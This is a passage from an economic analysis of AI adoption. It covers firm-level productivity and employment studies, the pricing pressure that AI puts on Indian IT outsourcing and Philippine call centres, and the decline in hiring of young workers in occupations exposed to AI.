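Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, looked for the same pattern in the quarterly accounts of 13,331 listed firms worldwide from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model to identify from earnings calls which firms were actually using or investing in AI. A firm counted as an adopter once it had described doing so in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with similar firms in the same sector that never became adopters.

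The table shows how much faster or slower adopters grew than their matched firms, in percentage points a year, over roughly the first three years after adoption.

| Growth compared with matched firms | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Employment | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (marginally significant) |

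Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.4 points a year more slowly than non-adopters'. Three years at that rate would leave adopters about 4% behind, a gap as large as the European gain. After ChatGPT, adopters' revenue per employee grew faster instead. The estimated gain is 1.6 points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 3.3. About half of it came from slower growth in staff, and the other half from a rise in revenue that could be due to chance.

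Rice and Guerrini find a J-curve before ChatGPT and the beginning of labour savings after it. But most of the first three years of data from a firm that adopted AI in early 2020 fall in the earlier period, and the rest fall in the later one. The improvement could therefore come from better AI or from older adopters reaching the upward part of the J-curve. These explanations have different implications for a firm adopting AI today.

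Firms may also talk about AI without using it much, or announce it while they restructure for other reasons. Over the full period, employment growth slowed most clearly at medium-sized firms, where it was 1.9 points lower. The slowdown at small and large firms was too small to distinguish from chance.

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) compared American banks that mentioned generative AI in their financial filings with banks that did not. After ChatGPT's release, return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) fell by 4.3 percentage points in the first group, and by 5.2 points at its smaller banks. The paper interprets this as the start of a J-curve, in which the costs of adoption reduce profit before the gains arrive, but it shows no recovery. So large a fall is also hard to attribute to AI spending. For a bank that normally earns 12%, losing 4.3 points would remove more than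 a third of its profit, and few banks can have spent that much on generative AI. Interest rates seem a likelier cause, because they rose sharply in the same period and hurt some banks far more than others.

### Hiring at firms that pay for AI

Payment records show whether a firm uses AI more reliably than earnings calls do. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked card and bill payments handled by Ramp, where two of the three work, to employment records that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. Their data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI vendors at least $100.

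The researchers grouped adopters by how much they spent per employee in those three months, and compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. The top third averaged $33.67 a month and the rest $2.78, both far below Uber's cap of $1,500.

Over the first two years, the heavy spenders employed 10.2% more people on average than the comparison firms. Their entry-level staff grew by 12.0%, and they also added engineers, sales staff and customer service workers. The light spenders' employment did not change measurably. The gap between the heavy spenders and the comparison firms widened from 2% after three months to 21% after a year and 32% after 18 months. The paper's suggested explanation is that firms first learn how to use AI and then hire.

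AI probably caused only a small part of this growth. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, so it paid about $10,800 a year for AI. An extra 10.2% is 2.7 people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary, more than 30 times the spending on AI. The firms could have covered that cost if AI helped them win a lot of new business, but it seems more likely that many of them raised money from investors or won large orders, and spent the money on both AI and staff. Venture capital funds had invested in 34% of adopters and 9.5% of the firms that never adopted AI.

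Comparing early with later adopters removes some of this problem, because both are the kind of firm that buys AI. But the comparison doesn't help if firms start buying AI just when they start to grow. There is a hint of this in the data. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months tested, the heavy spenders' employment already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms, while chance alone would produce about 0.5 such months on average.

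The study has no data on output either. If a firm employs 10% more people and sells 5% more, it has grown but become less productive. Payroll also leaves out freelancers, so a firm can replace labour with AI while its own staff grows. Kharazian and colleagues describe an earlier study by Stevens in which firms that had relied on online freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT's release and adopted AI more heavily. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI.

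### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences come from what each study counts as AI use. In her review of the data on firms, Babina distinguishes firms that build their own AI capability from firms that buy it.

Babina's own research concerns the builders. Using 15 years of data on employees with AI skills at US public companies, she found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, which is fairly large for these firms, went with about one percentage point more productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024, or roughly 6% over six years. The gains built up gradually and came mainly from AI staff who turned the firm's knowledge into lasting systems, data and procedures. In earlier work, she and three co-authors found that companies investing in AI also grew faster in sales and employment, mostly by developing new products. This growth was concentrated in larger firms.

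*Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) reports that 70% of German firms that used AI in 2023 had bought it from others, up from 60% in 2019, while about 15% had developed it themselves. An insurer that subscribes to an AI service shouldn't expect the same gains as a company that employs its own AI engineers.

The table sets out the main estimates.

| Study | Firms and period | What the study measures | Result |
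|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU firms, five years of data | Labour productivity of firms using big data analytics or AI | +4%, no fall in employment |
| Siedschlag and Duran | Irish firms, 2013–2024 | Productivity of firms using AI | Small, delayed and short-lived gain |
| McElheran and colleagues | US manufacturers, 2017 and 2021 | Productivity of factories using industrial AI | Early loss, later gain for those that recovered |
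| Rice and Guerrini | Listed firms worldwide, 2010–2025 | Growth in revenue per employee at firms describing their AI use | −1.4 points a year before ChatGPT, +1.6 after |
| Kikuchi | US banks, 2018–2025 | Return on equity of banks mentioning generative AI | −4.3 points |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms, 2021–2026 | Employment at firms paying for AI | +10.2% for heavy spenders, no change for light spenders |
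| Babina | US public companies, 2018–2024 | Productivity growth per standard deviation of AI investment | About +1 point a year |

Several of these studies count any use of AI as adoption, so they treat a firm with a few chatbot licences the same as one that has rebuilt its warehouse around AI. If a tenth of adopters gain 30% and the rest gain 1%, the average gain is 3.9%. That is almost exactly the European result, but it would be a poor forecast for any of these firms.

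Much of the evidence concerns predictive AI, which estimates things such as next week's demand or the chance that a machine will fail. Generative AI writes text and code, so it affects different jobs and needs different preparation. The Irish data begin nine years before ChatGPT, and the European survey doesn't separate AI from big data analytics, so neither is a good guide to what current AI agents can do for a firm.

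Studies that measure revenue can also miss gains that reach customers through lower prices. Kikuchi measures profit, and Kharazian and colleagues measure staff numbers. Both are even further than revenue from physical output, which the experiments on support workers and programmers were meant to measure.

Finally, stronger firms adopt first. In the Ramp data, the median adopter's workforce had grown by 6.0% in the year before it adopted AI, compared with 1.6% at firms that never did. Anyone simply comparing the two groups would have attributed to AI 4.4 percentage points of growth that came before adoption. In Germany, Czarnitzki and colleagues found that firms doing continuous research and development were about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms that did none. Matching can adjust for differences like these, which are recorded in the data, but not for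 unrecorded ones, such as a new chief executive who brings in AI and closes a failing division in the same month.

The European and Irish results are probably the most relevant to an ordinary firm that buys its AI. They suggest an average gain of at most a few per cent in the first years, and that gain may not last. The surveys of executives also pointed to small average effects, so the two kinds of evidence are closer than the range of estimates suggests.

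### What the national figures add

A company's sales growth can include sales taken from other firms, which largely cancel out in national statistics. But many other things affect national productivity, and economists disagree about how much of its recent growth is due to AI.

Brynjolfsson, who worked on both the customer-support and American factory studies, is among the optimists. In early 2026, he attributed a US productivity boom to the first returns on AI investment, according to heise online. By his figures, productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, about twice the average of the previous ten years.

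Economists at the European Central Bank also think the gains from AI may be partly visible in euro-area productivity growth, which has been improving for several quarters. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office but is yet to transform* (2026) reports their survey of about 20,000 people. AI use rose from 26% to 52% of workers between 2024 and 2026, and the median user saved three hours a week, nearly 8% of working time. If the new users all saved that much and turned all the saved time into output, output per hour would have risen by about 2% in two years. The Danish and British evidence on AI office assistants suggests that much of the saved time never becomes output, so the actual gain is probably well below 2%.

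The employment figures are less disputed. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear evidence that an industry's use of AI was related to changes in its employment.

Productivity gains at individual firms could be hard to detect in the US total. In the Census Bureau's survey, firms that used AI in a business function employed 32% of workers. If all of them had matched the 4% European gain, national productivity would be about 1.3% higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is roughly 0.4 points a year, less than the change in productivity growth between 2023 and 2024.

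Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, are more cautious than Brynjolfsson. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far. Their main reason is that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI had spread. This is a strong objection to crediting AI with the whole boom, though AI may still have contributed modestly in 2025. The economists still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity as firms learn to use it better. When they did most of their analysis, in June 2026, most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

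## IT outsourcing: firms that sell hours of work

National and industry averages hide AI's effect on companies that sell the hours of work it saves. India's information technology (IT) services firms write and maintain software for banks, retailers and manufacturers abroad, and run routine office work such as payroll. Reuters' *India’s Infosys lowers annual revenue growth forecast* (2026) puts the size of the industry at $315 billion. The largest company, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). Infosys, the second largest, had 328,594 in March, according to its annual report, *delivering value*.

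### Labour is both the main cost and the product

Infosys (2026) reports spending 53% of its revenue on its own staff and another 9% on subcontractors in the year to March 2026. Staff made up 67% of its total cost, or 78% with subcontractors. The staff share is close to the 70% at the invented call-centre operator and far above the manufacturer's 20%.

A firm with such a high labour share should gain a lot from AI, but only if its sales don't fall. If AI cuts the hours programmers need by 30%, an outsourcing firm that bills by the hour loses the revenue from those hours, while a bank that employs its own programmers still collects the same fees from the same customers.

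Take a contract for 1,000 hours a year, billed at $50 an hour, with staff who cost $35 an hour. AI removes 30% of the hours and costs $2,000.

| | Revenue | Staff | AI | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $35,000 | none | $15,000 |
| Hourly billing, spare staff leave the payroll or do other paid work | $35,000 | $24,500 | $2,000 | $8,500 |
| Hourly billing, spare staff sit idle | $35,000 | $35,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
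| Fixed price, until renewal | $50,000 | $24,500 | $2,000 | $23,500 |
| Fixed price, after a 30% cut at renewal | $35,000 | $24,500 | $2,000 | $8,500 |

Under hourly billing, the supplier is worse off with AI, even if it finds other work for everyone. A fixed price lets it keep the saving, but only if it can use the spare hours. If the staff sit idle, its margin falls to $13,000.

The supplier doesn't have to pass the whole saving on to the client at renewal. It needs revenue of $41,500 to earn its old margin of $15,000, so it earns more than before if the client accepts a price cut of less than 17%. A client who knows that the work now takes 30% fewer hours will push for a larger cut, and rival bidders will also push the price down.

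The date of the renewal matters nearly as much as the size of the cut. Under a fixed price, the supplier earns an extra $8,500 a year until renewal. After a 30% cut, it earns $6,500 a year less than it did before AI. If renewal is two years away, the supplier earns an extra $17,000 first, which offsets more than two and a half years of the lower margin. If the client reopens the contract after six months, the extra $4,250 offsets about eight months.

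Lower prices could also bring in more work. After a 30% price cut, the supplier needs 43% more contracts to keep all its staff busy and 76% more to earn its old profit. The price elasticity of demand would have to be 1 to reach the first figure and about 1.6 to reach the second, so an outsourcing firm's profit can fall even if it cuts no jobs.

### How clients are changing the contracts

Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts*, report that the industry is tying more of its fees to results instead of hours, while clients demand steep price cuts. Executives also told them that contracts are getting shorter and that some clients now use AI to do the work themselves. When a client does the work itself, the supplier loses the whole $50,000 instead of 30% of it.

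Malik (2026), in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*, reports that outcome-based contracts are becoming more common relative to both hourly and fixed-price contracts. Under an outcome-based contract, a supplier might earn a set fee for each invoice it processes correctly. As with a fixed price, it keeps the savings from any hours it cuts until the client renegotiates the fee. But it also takes on a new risk, because it can miss the target for reasons outside its control, such as bad data from the client.

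*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that clients are asking to change their contracts before renewal because AI has cut the time and number of people the work needs. Infosys' chief executive, Salil Parekh, also said in the company's July *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that clients sometimes raise AI savings in the middle of a contract, often after an AI company announces progress. Infosys' large contracts typically last three to five years, which is a long time to hold a price while models improve this fast.

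On the same call the chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said clients had always wanted some productivity savings at renewal and that "AI led deflation" now added to these. Analysts asked twice how large the deflation was. Infosys declined to give a figure but said its prices were still rising on average, though by less than it had expected.

Prices can rise during AI deflation, because a supplier that charges more per hour can still lose revenue if the job needs fewer hours. Part of the price increase may also come from new kinds of work. Infosys said it gets better prices for AI skills and consulting.

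### Is it AI or weak demand?

Infosys' revenue grew 3.1% at constant exchange rates in the year to March 2026, according to AAP's *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026). The company first forecast growth of 1.5–3.5% for the current year. It lowered the top of that range to 3% in July, then cut the range to 1–2% in October.

The new range includes growth from acquisitions. In July, Infosys said companies it had recently bought would contribute about 1.7 percentage points of the year's growth. If that is still right, the middle of the range implies that the rest of Infosys will shrink slightly.

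Executives blame several things besides AI. In April Infosys (2026) described client spending as "guarded" and said clients were more interested in cutting costs than in new projects. By October Parekh was citing wars, interest rates and tariffs, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026).

Two other causes are specific to Infosys. It expected to lose slightly over 1% of revenue because a European manufacturer was spending less and Infosys had decided not to pursue some of its contracts. It expected to lose another 0.75–1% by moving work from clients' offices abroad to India, where it charges less per hour. Together these reduce growth by about two percentage points, which is more than the growth Infosys now expects.

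Sanghrajka said the European case had nothing to do with AI, and that the contracts no longer made commercial sense. But he also said Infosys turns down deals that assume unrealistic productivity gains. Rivals who promise large AI savings can make a contract unprofitable for everyone else, so the commercial explanation doesn't rule out AI.

Infosys also reported selling less work than it had expected. This could reflect weak demand or AI, since volume falls both when a client cancels a project and when AI lets a client buy 700 hours instead of 1,000.

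In July–September, Infosys' revenue from retailers fell 7.7% from a year earlier and revenue from technology companies fell 17.3%, while revenue from energy and utility clients rose 7.3%. Parekh had said that clients in most industries were asking for AI savings, so those requests alone can't easily explain such different results. This suggests that the state of each industry matters too. However, technology companies are also the quickest to use AI themselves, so AI may have caused part of the fall in revenue from them.

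Rivals' results vary as well. Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) reports that Tech Mahindra, a smaller competitor, grew by 7.2%, while sector growth stayed in the low single digits.

AI is lowering what clients pay for traditional work, but the published figures don't show whether AI or weak demand has cost these firms more revenue. The price pressure should outlast the current slowdown. The brokerage Systematix expects it to grow in the near to medium term, even as clients order more AI projects, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

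### New AI work and steady profits

AI services made up 10.5% of Infosys's revenue in July–September, up from 8.2% in the previous quarter, according to *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026). These services include building AI agents for clients, preparing data and modernising old software. For one healthcare company, Infosys built agents that check whether patients qualify for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The check used to take six to eight days and now takes about four minutes.

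AI revenue grew from roughly $417 million to $540 million in one quarter. Total revenue grew by $63 million, from $5,082 million to $5,145 million, so all other revenue fell by about $60 million, or 1.3%.

Some of that AI revenue probably comes from work Infosys was already doing, since a client may replace a traditional contract with one built around AI. Infosys tries to avoid counting such work by excluding existing projects to which it has merely added AI. If traditional revenue kept falling at that rate, it would shrink by about 5% a year, and AI revenue would have to grow by 43% a year to keep the total flat. AI revenue grew 29% in the last quarter alone, which is fast enough for now, but it is unlikely to keep up that pace for long.

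TCS says its AI revenue has reached $3.1 billion, more than 10% of sales. This must be an annual rate, because its total revenue for the quarter was about $7.7 billion. Business Today's *TCS Q2 FY27 results* (2026) reports that revenue in rupees rose 11.2% from a year earlier. Much of the rise probably came from the weaker rupee, which turned growth of 1.5% at Infosys into 10.7% in rupees.

The weaker rupee also makes profit margins a poor measure of AI's effect. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports operating margins of 24% at TCS and 21% at Infosys for July–September and attributes them partly to AI-led productivity measures. But Infosys pays most of its staff in rupees, and in its own breakdown for the previous quarter, the currency's fall added 0.7 percentage points to its margin, compared with 0.2 from its efficiency programme.

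Infosys has so far avoided the worst case in the contract table, in which idle staff stay on the payroll. In April–June its employees, excluding trainees, spent 84.9% of their time on paid client work, up 1.9 percentage points from the previous quarter. Investors are less confident about the future, and TCS shares lost more than a third of their value between the start of 2026 and early October.

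Low wages make AI harder for an outsourcing firm to justify. Infosys spends about $33,000 a year per employee, including better-paid staff abroad. A coding tool at Uber's cap of $18,000 a year would cost more than half of that. More than 80,000 Infosys employees already use tools such as Claude Code, and if each spent close to Uber's cap, the bill would be about $1.4 billion a year, a third of Infosys' profit before tax. Clients pay Infosys about $61,000 a year per employee, so AI looks nearly twice as good a bargain to them as to Infosys.

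### Lawyers, consultants and software sold per user

Law firms also bill most of their business clients by the hour. If AI cuts a contract review from ten hours to seven, a firm charging $500 an hour bills $3,500 instead of $5,000. To bill the original $5,000, it would have to charge about $714 an hour. A firm hired for its judgement in a large lawsuit may be able to raise its rate by much of that difference, because the client has more to lose from a bad lawyer than from a high rate. Clients can compare firms more easily on routine work, and firms are more inclined to quote a fixed fee for it. With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving from AI until a competitor quotes less.

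Consulting firms have gone further in charging for results. McKinsey said in late 2025 that about a quarter of its fees came from work priced on outcomes. Accenture has started charging heavy AI use to client projects or other budgets, which suggests that firms will bill for tokens as well as people. Clients that pay separately for tokens will expect to be billed for fewer hours.

Software companies that charge per user can lose revenue when AI lets their clients cut staff, without saving any labour of their own. Suppose a vendor charges $100 a month for each of a client's 100 support workers. If AI lets the client manage with 70, the vendor's revenue falls from $120,000 a year to $84,000. An outsourcing firm that loses 30% of its hours can stop paying workers for them, but the vendor still has to maintain the same program, so nearly all of the lost $36,000 comes out of profit.

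Vendors have responded by charging for the work their software does. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at a list price of $2 per conversation. At that price, the vendor in the example would need 18,000 AI conversations a year, or about 50 a day, to replace the lost revenue. It would also have to pay for the computing behind each conversation, whereas an extra user of ordinary software costs it almost nothing.

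### Engineering graduates in India

Most of the hours that Indian firms sell are worked by young engineers under a smaller number of experienced ones, so a slowdown affects new graduates first. *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (The Economist, 2026) reports that around six million Indians, about 1% of the country's workforce, work in IT. It concludes that the industry is holding up but that AI is making life harder for many graduates.

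Infosys hired about 85,000 graduates in the year to March 2022, when clients were spending heavily on technology after the start of the pandemic, and fewer than 12,000 in the year to March 2024. Most of that fall came before AI agents could do much programming. Hiring has since partly recovered, to 20,000 in the year to March 2026, and the company plans to recruit another 20,000 this year. AI may be one reason hiring hasn't recovered further.

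Even 20,000 is small compared with the supply of engineering graduates. India's technical education regulator, AICTE, approved about 1.5 million first-year engineering places for 2024–25. Colleges don't fill all of them, and many graduates go into other fields, but a company would still have to hire on the scale of 2022 to make a noticeable difference.

Infosys can shrink without dismissing anyone. About 13% of its employees, roughly 43,000 people, leave each year, and 20,000 graduates replace fewer than half of them. In April–June its workforce fell by 500, but it would have fallen by more than 2,500 without the people it gained by buying companies. Parekh says Infosys has retrained staff instead of cutting jobs. He thinks the same work may need fewer people, but that there is more work to do.

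TCS's headcount is growing again, with 4,258 employees added in July–September, according to Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026). Ramkumar Ramamoorthy, a partner at the advisory firm Catalincs, warned in Business Standard against reading such increases as a revival, because companies bring in most of their campus recruits between July and December. A 0.7% increase is modest for the busiest recruitment season, but it counts against predictions of an imminent collapse.

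Some of the work that outsourcing firms lose stays in India. Many multinationals run their own offices there, known as global capability centres, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2024, according to Nasscom, the industry's trade body. Infosys reports that its financial clients' centres are still expanding. An engineer may therefore keep the same kind of job even when the outsourcing firm loses the contract. New graduates benefit less if the centres prefer people with experience.

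### Call-centre workers in the Philippines

Outsourcing matters more to the Philippine labour market than to India's. The industry's trade body, IBPAP, counted about 1.82 million workers in 2024 and revenue of $38 billion, mainly from call centres and other office work for foreign companies. Those workers are nearly 4% of everyone employed in the country, several times IT's share of India's workforce.

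Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results, mostly from Philippine workers, imply a 13% saving in hours. Across the whole industry, that would remove the work of about 237,000 people unless clients sent 15% more work, which would take about three years at 5% growth a year. This estimate is crude, because the industry also does accounting and medical records, and because AI agents could save more hours.

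Cheap labour protects some of these jobs better than others. IBPAP's figures imply revenue of about $21,000 per worker, or a little over $10 an hour. At that rate, a worker who solves 2.3 technical problems an hour, as workers with the assistant did in the software company's study, costs the client about $4.60 per problem, more than twice Agentforce's original price of $2. But a worker who handles 15 short, simple chats an hour costs about 70 cents per chat, well below that price.

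At those prices, AI would replace the slower, more skilled work first, provided it could solve the problems, and people would keep the simple chats. But the price of AI is falling quickly, and AI agents handle simple queries most reliably. If the price fell below 70 cents, both kinds of job would be at risk, and a call centre could keep the simple work only by cutting its rates.

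## Entry-level and clerical jobs: where labour demand has moved

Young people looking for office work in the United States face a similar squeeze to India's engineering graduates. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, using records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Other economists dispute how much of the squeeze AI has caused. Clerical workers face a different problem, because many already have the jobs that AI threatens and would struggle to move to others.

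### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The latest version of the payroll study, from August 2026, follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' middle exposure score, and workers into six age groups.

They found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

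Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start). This shortfall has widened from 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

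The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. A small cut in a firm's workforce can mean a large cut in its hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 staff, and each year 15 leave and are replaced by 15 graduates. If the firm decides it can manage with 95 people, it hires 10 graduates that year, a third fewer than usual, without laying anyone off.

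Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which separates those where people have it do a task for them from those where it helps them do the task themselves. In occupations where having Claude do the task was more common by one standard deviation, a fairly large difference, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 50. Using Claude for help was not linked to a fall in employment among the young, and went with slightly faster growth among workers in their forties.

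This contrast is some of the best evidence that AI plays a part, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously depend on how people use Claude. But the classification describes how Claude's users do tasks, and their employers may use AI differently.

The researchers suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. Beginners mostly offer this kind of knowledge, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, such as how to calm a difficult client, which they pick up through practice.

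### Interest rates, over-hiring and the missing graduates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have good evidence that technology companies don't explain their result. It hardly changed when they left out computer occupations, and became only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. To test other explanations, they compared the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI at firms with records back to 2018. The table shows how far growth in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth lagged behind growth in the least exposed, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

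| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because they affect construction far more than most office work. The measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the harm to office work. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

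Education is a much bigger problem for the study, since adjusting for it halves the gap. If graduates' jobs are shrinking because AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If they are shrinking for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because none of the least exposed occupations has many graduates to compare. But exposed jobs that need no degree have also lost young workers, so education can't explain the whole gap. With all three adjustments, the plausible range runs from a 19-point loss to a 3-point gain.

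Some of the decline may also have begun before AI tools spread. Early in the pandemic, the most exposed jobs gained on the least exposed, leading by 13 points by mid-2020, but they had lost this lead by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their earlier over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. This is strong evidence that over-hiring doesn't explain the whole decline, though another lasting change that began around the same time could explain the rest.

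The evidence is now weaker in one respect. Young workers in exposed jobs might be concentrated at firms that are doing badly. To rule this out, earlier versions of the study compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, and reported a relative fall of 13% and later 16%. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, these estimates still pointed to a fall but depended more on the exact method. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the new version, they concede that this raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role. The 19% figure they now emphasise is not adjusted for firms, so it should be compared with the 15% for July 2025, which was calculated in the same way, rather than with the earlier 13% and 16%.

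It is also uncertain how well the payroll records represent the country. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and jobs exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those surveys to study the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates entered the job market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also tried including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. The unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher by this measure, but it still had not risen significantly.

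Both results can be right. If a graduate who wanted to be an analyst works in a shop instead, employment in the exposed occupation is lower, but unemployment is no higher. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. The survey is also too small to detect a modest rise in unemployment. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and that most of the change is still to come.

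### The case for blaming remote work

A rival explanation is that firms became less willing to train beginners once their staff started working from home. Beginners need supervision and learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, which is harder to arrange remotely. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

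The effects of remote work and AI exposure are difficult to tell apart because they fall mostly on the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants score high on both, while electricians and janitors score low. When Lambert and Schindler looked at each separately, both predicted a fall of about five percentage points by 2025 in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and most of AI's disappeared. They also found that employers who had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer junior workers.

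In the payroll data, however, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The results may differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and identify juniors by job seniority, while the payroll study uses employers' records and identifies them by age.

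Even among jobs that people can't do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. It could well account for part of the decline in jobs such as consulting, though. The two causes may also reinforce each other, because firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

If remote work is the main reason firms hire fewer beginners, managers can make beginners worth hiring again by bringing them into the office more often. This would help much less if AI now does the work beginners used to do.

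### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores can't show whether an employer uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online profiles and job advertisements up to March 2025 to look for firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. They found 10,433 among about 281,000 American firms. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

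From 2015 until early 2023, junior employment followed similar paths at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. There was no similar change in the trend for senior employment. The fall was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI.

As in the payroll data, the main cause was less hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than if they had followed the trend at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a reduction of about 80%, relative to the pre-2023 average of 5.06 junior hires. But that average seems to cover all firms in the sample, and adopters are more than four times as large as the average firm. If they also hired four times as many juniors, the reduction was closer to 20%.

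The objections about interest rates and technology are weaker against this study than against most. Between 2015 and 2021, the firms that later adopted AI did not shrink more than others after unexpected rate rises, although the rises of 2022 and 2023 were much larger. The result also holds in comparisons restricted to firms in the same industry.

The timing is harder to explain, because few firms could have automated much junior work within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers expected AI to take over the work soon and hired fewer people to avoid dismissals later. If so, some of the decline resulted from managers' expectations, and firms that overestimated AI may start hiring juniors again. When the researchers instead measured from the date of each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8% lower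 after two years. This result is more convincing, because a shock that hit every firm in early 2023 would not produce declines timed to each firm's first advertisement.

These results seem to contradict trials, such as the one with support workers, in which AI helped beginners most. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile them by looking at a junior's whole job. AI takes over some tasks and speeds up the rest, so the firm needs fewer juniors for the same work. Juniors gain only if AI also lets them take on work that seniors used to do, or if the firm sells much more. In the job advertisements, tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior posts at firms that adopted AI, but senior tasks did not measurably move to juniors.

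Still, adopting AI may not reduce a firm's junior staff. In the Ramp payment data, the heaviest spenders on AI hired more entry-level staff, but they were mostly small firms, whereas the adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study tended to be much larger. A small firm with more orders than it can fill can grow by using juniors who work faster with AI, while a large firm with steady sales is more likely to hire fewer juniors.

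### Clerical jobs

Clerical work includes data entry, bookkeeping, filing and answering phones. It should be considered separately from entry-level professional work because a clerk may do it for a whole career, while a junior analyst expects to move on within a few years.

Finance chiefs named clerical work most often when Baslandze and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. For each occupation group, the researchers divided the number of firms that mentioned replacement by the number that mentioned only enhancement. A ratio above 1 means more firms expect AI to replace the work than only to improve it.

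| Occupation group | Replacement mentions per enhancement mention |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.03 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 |
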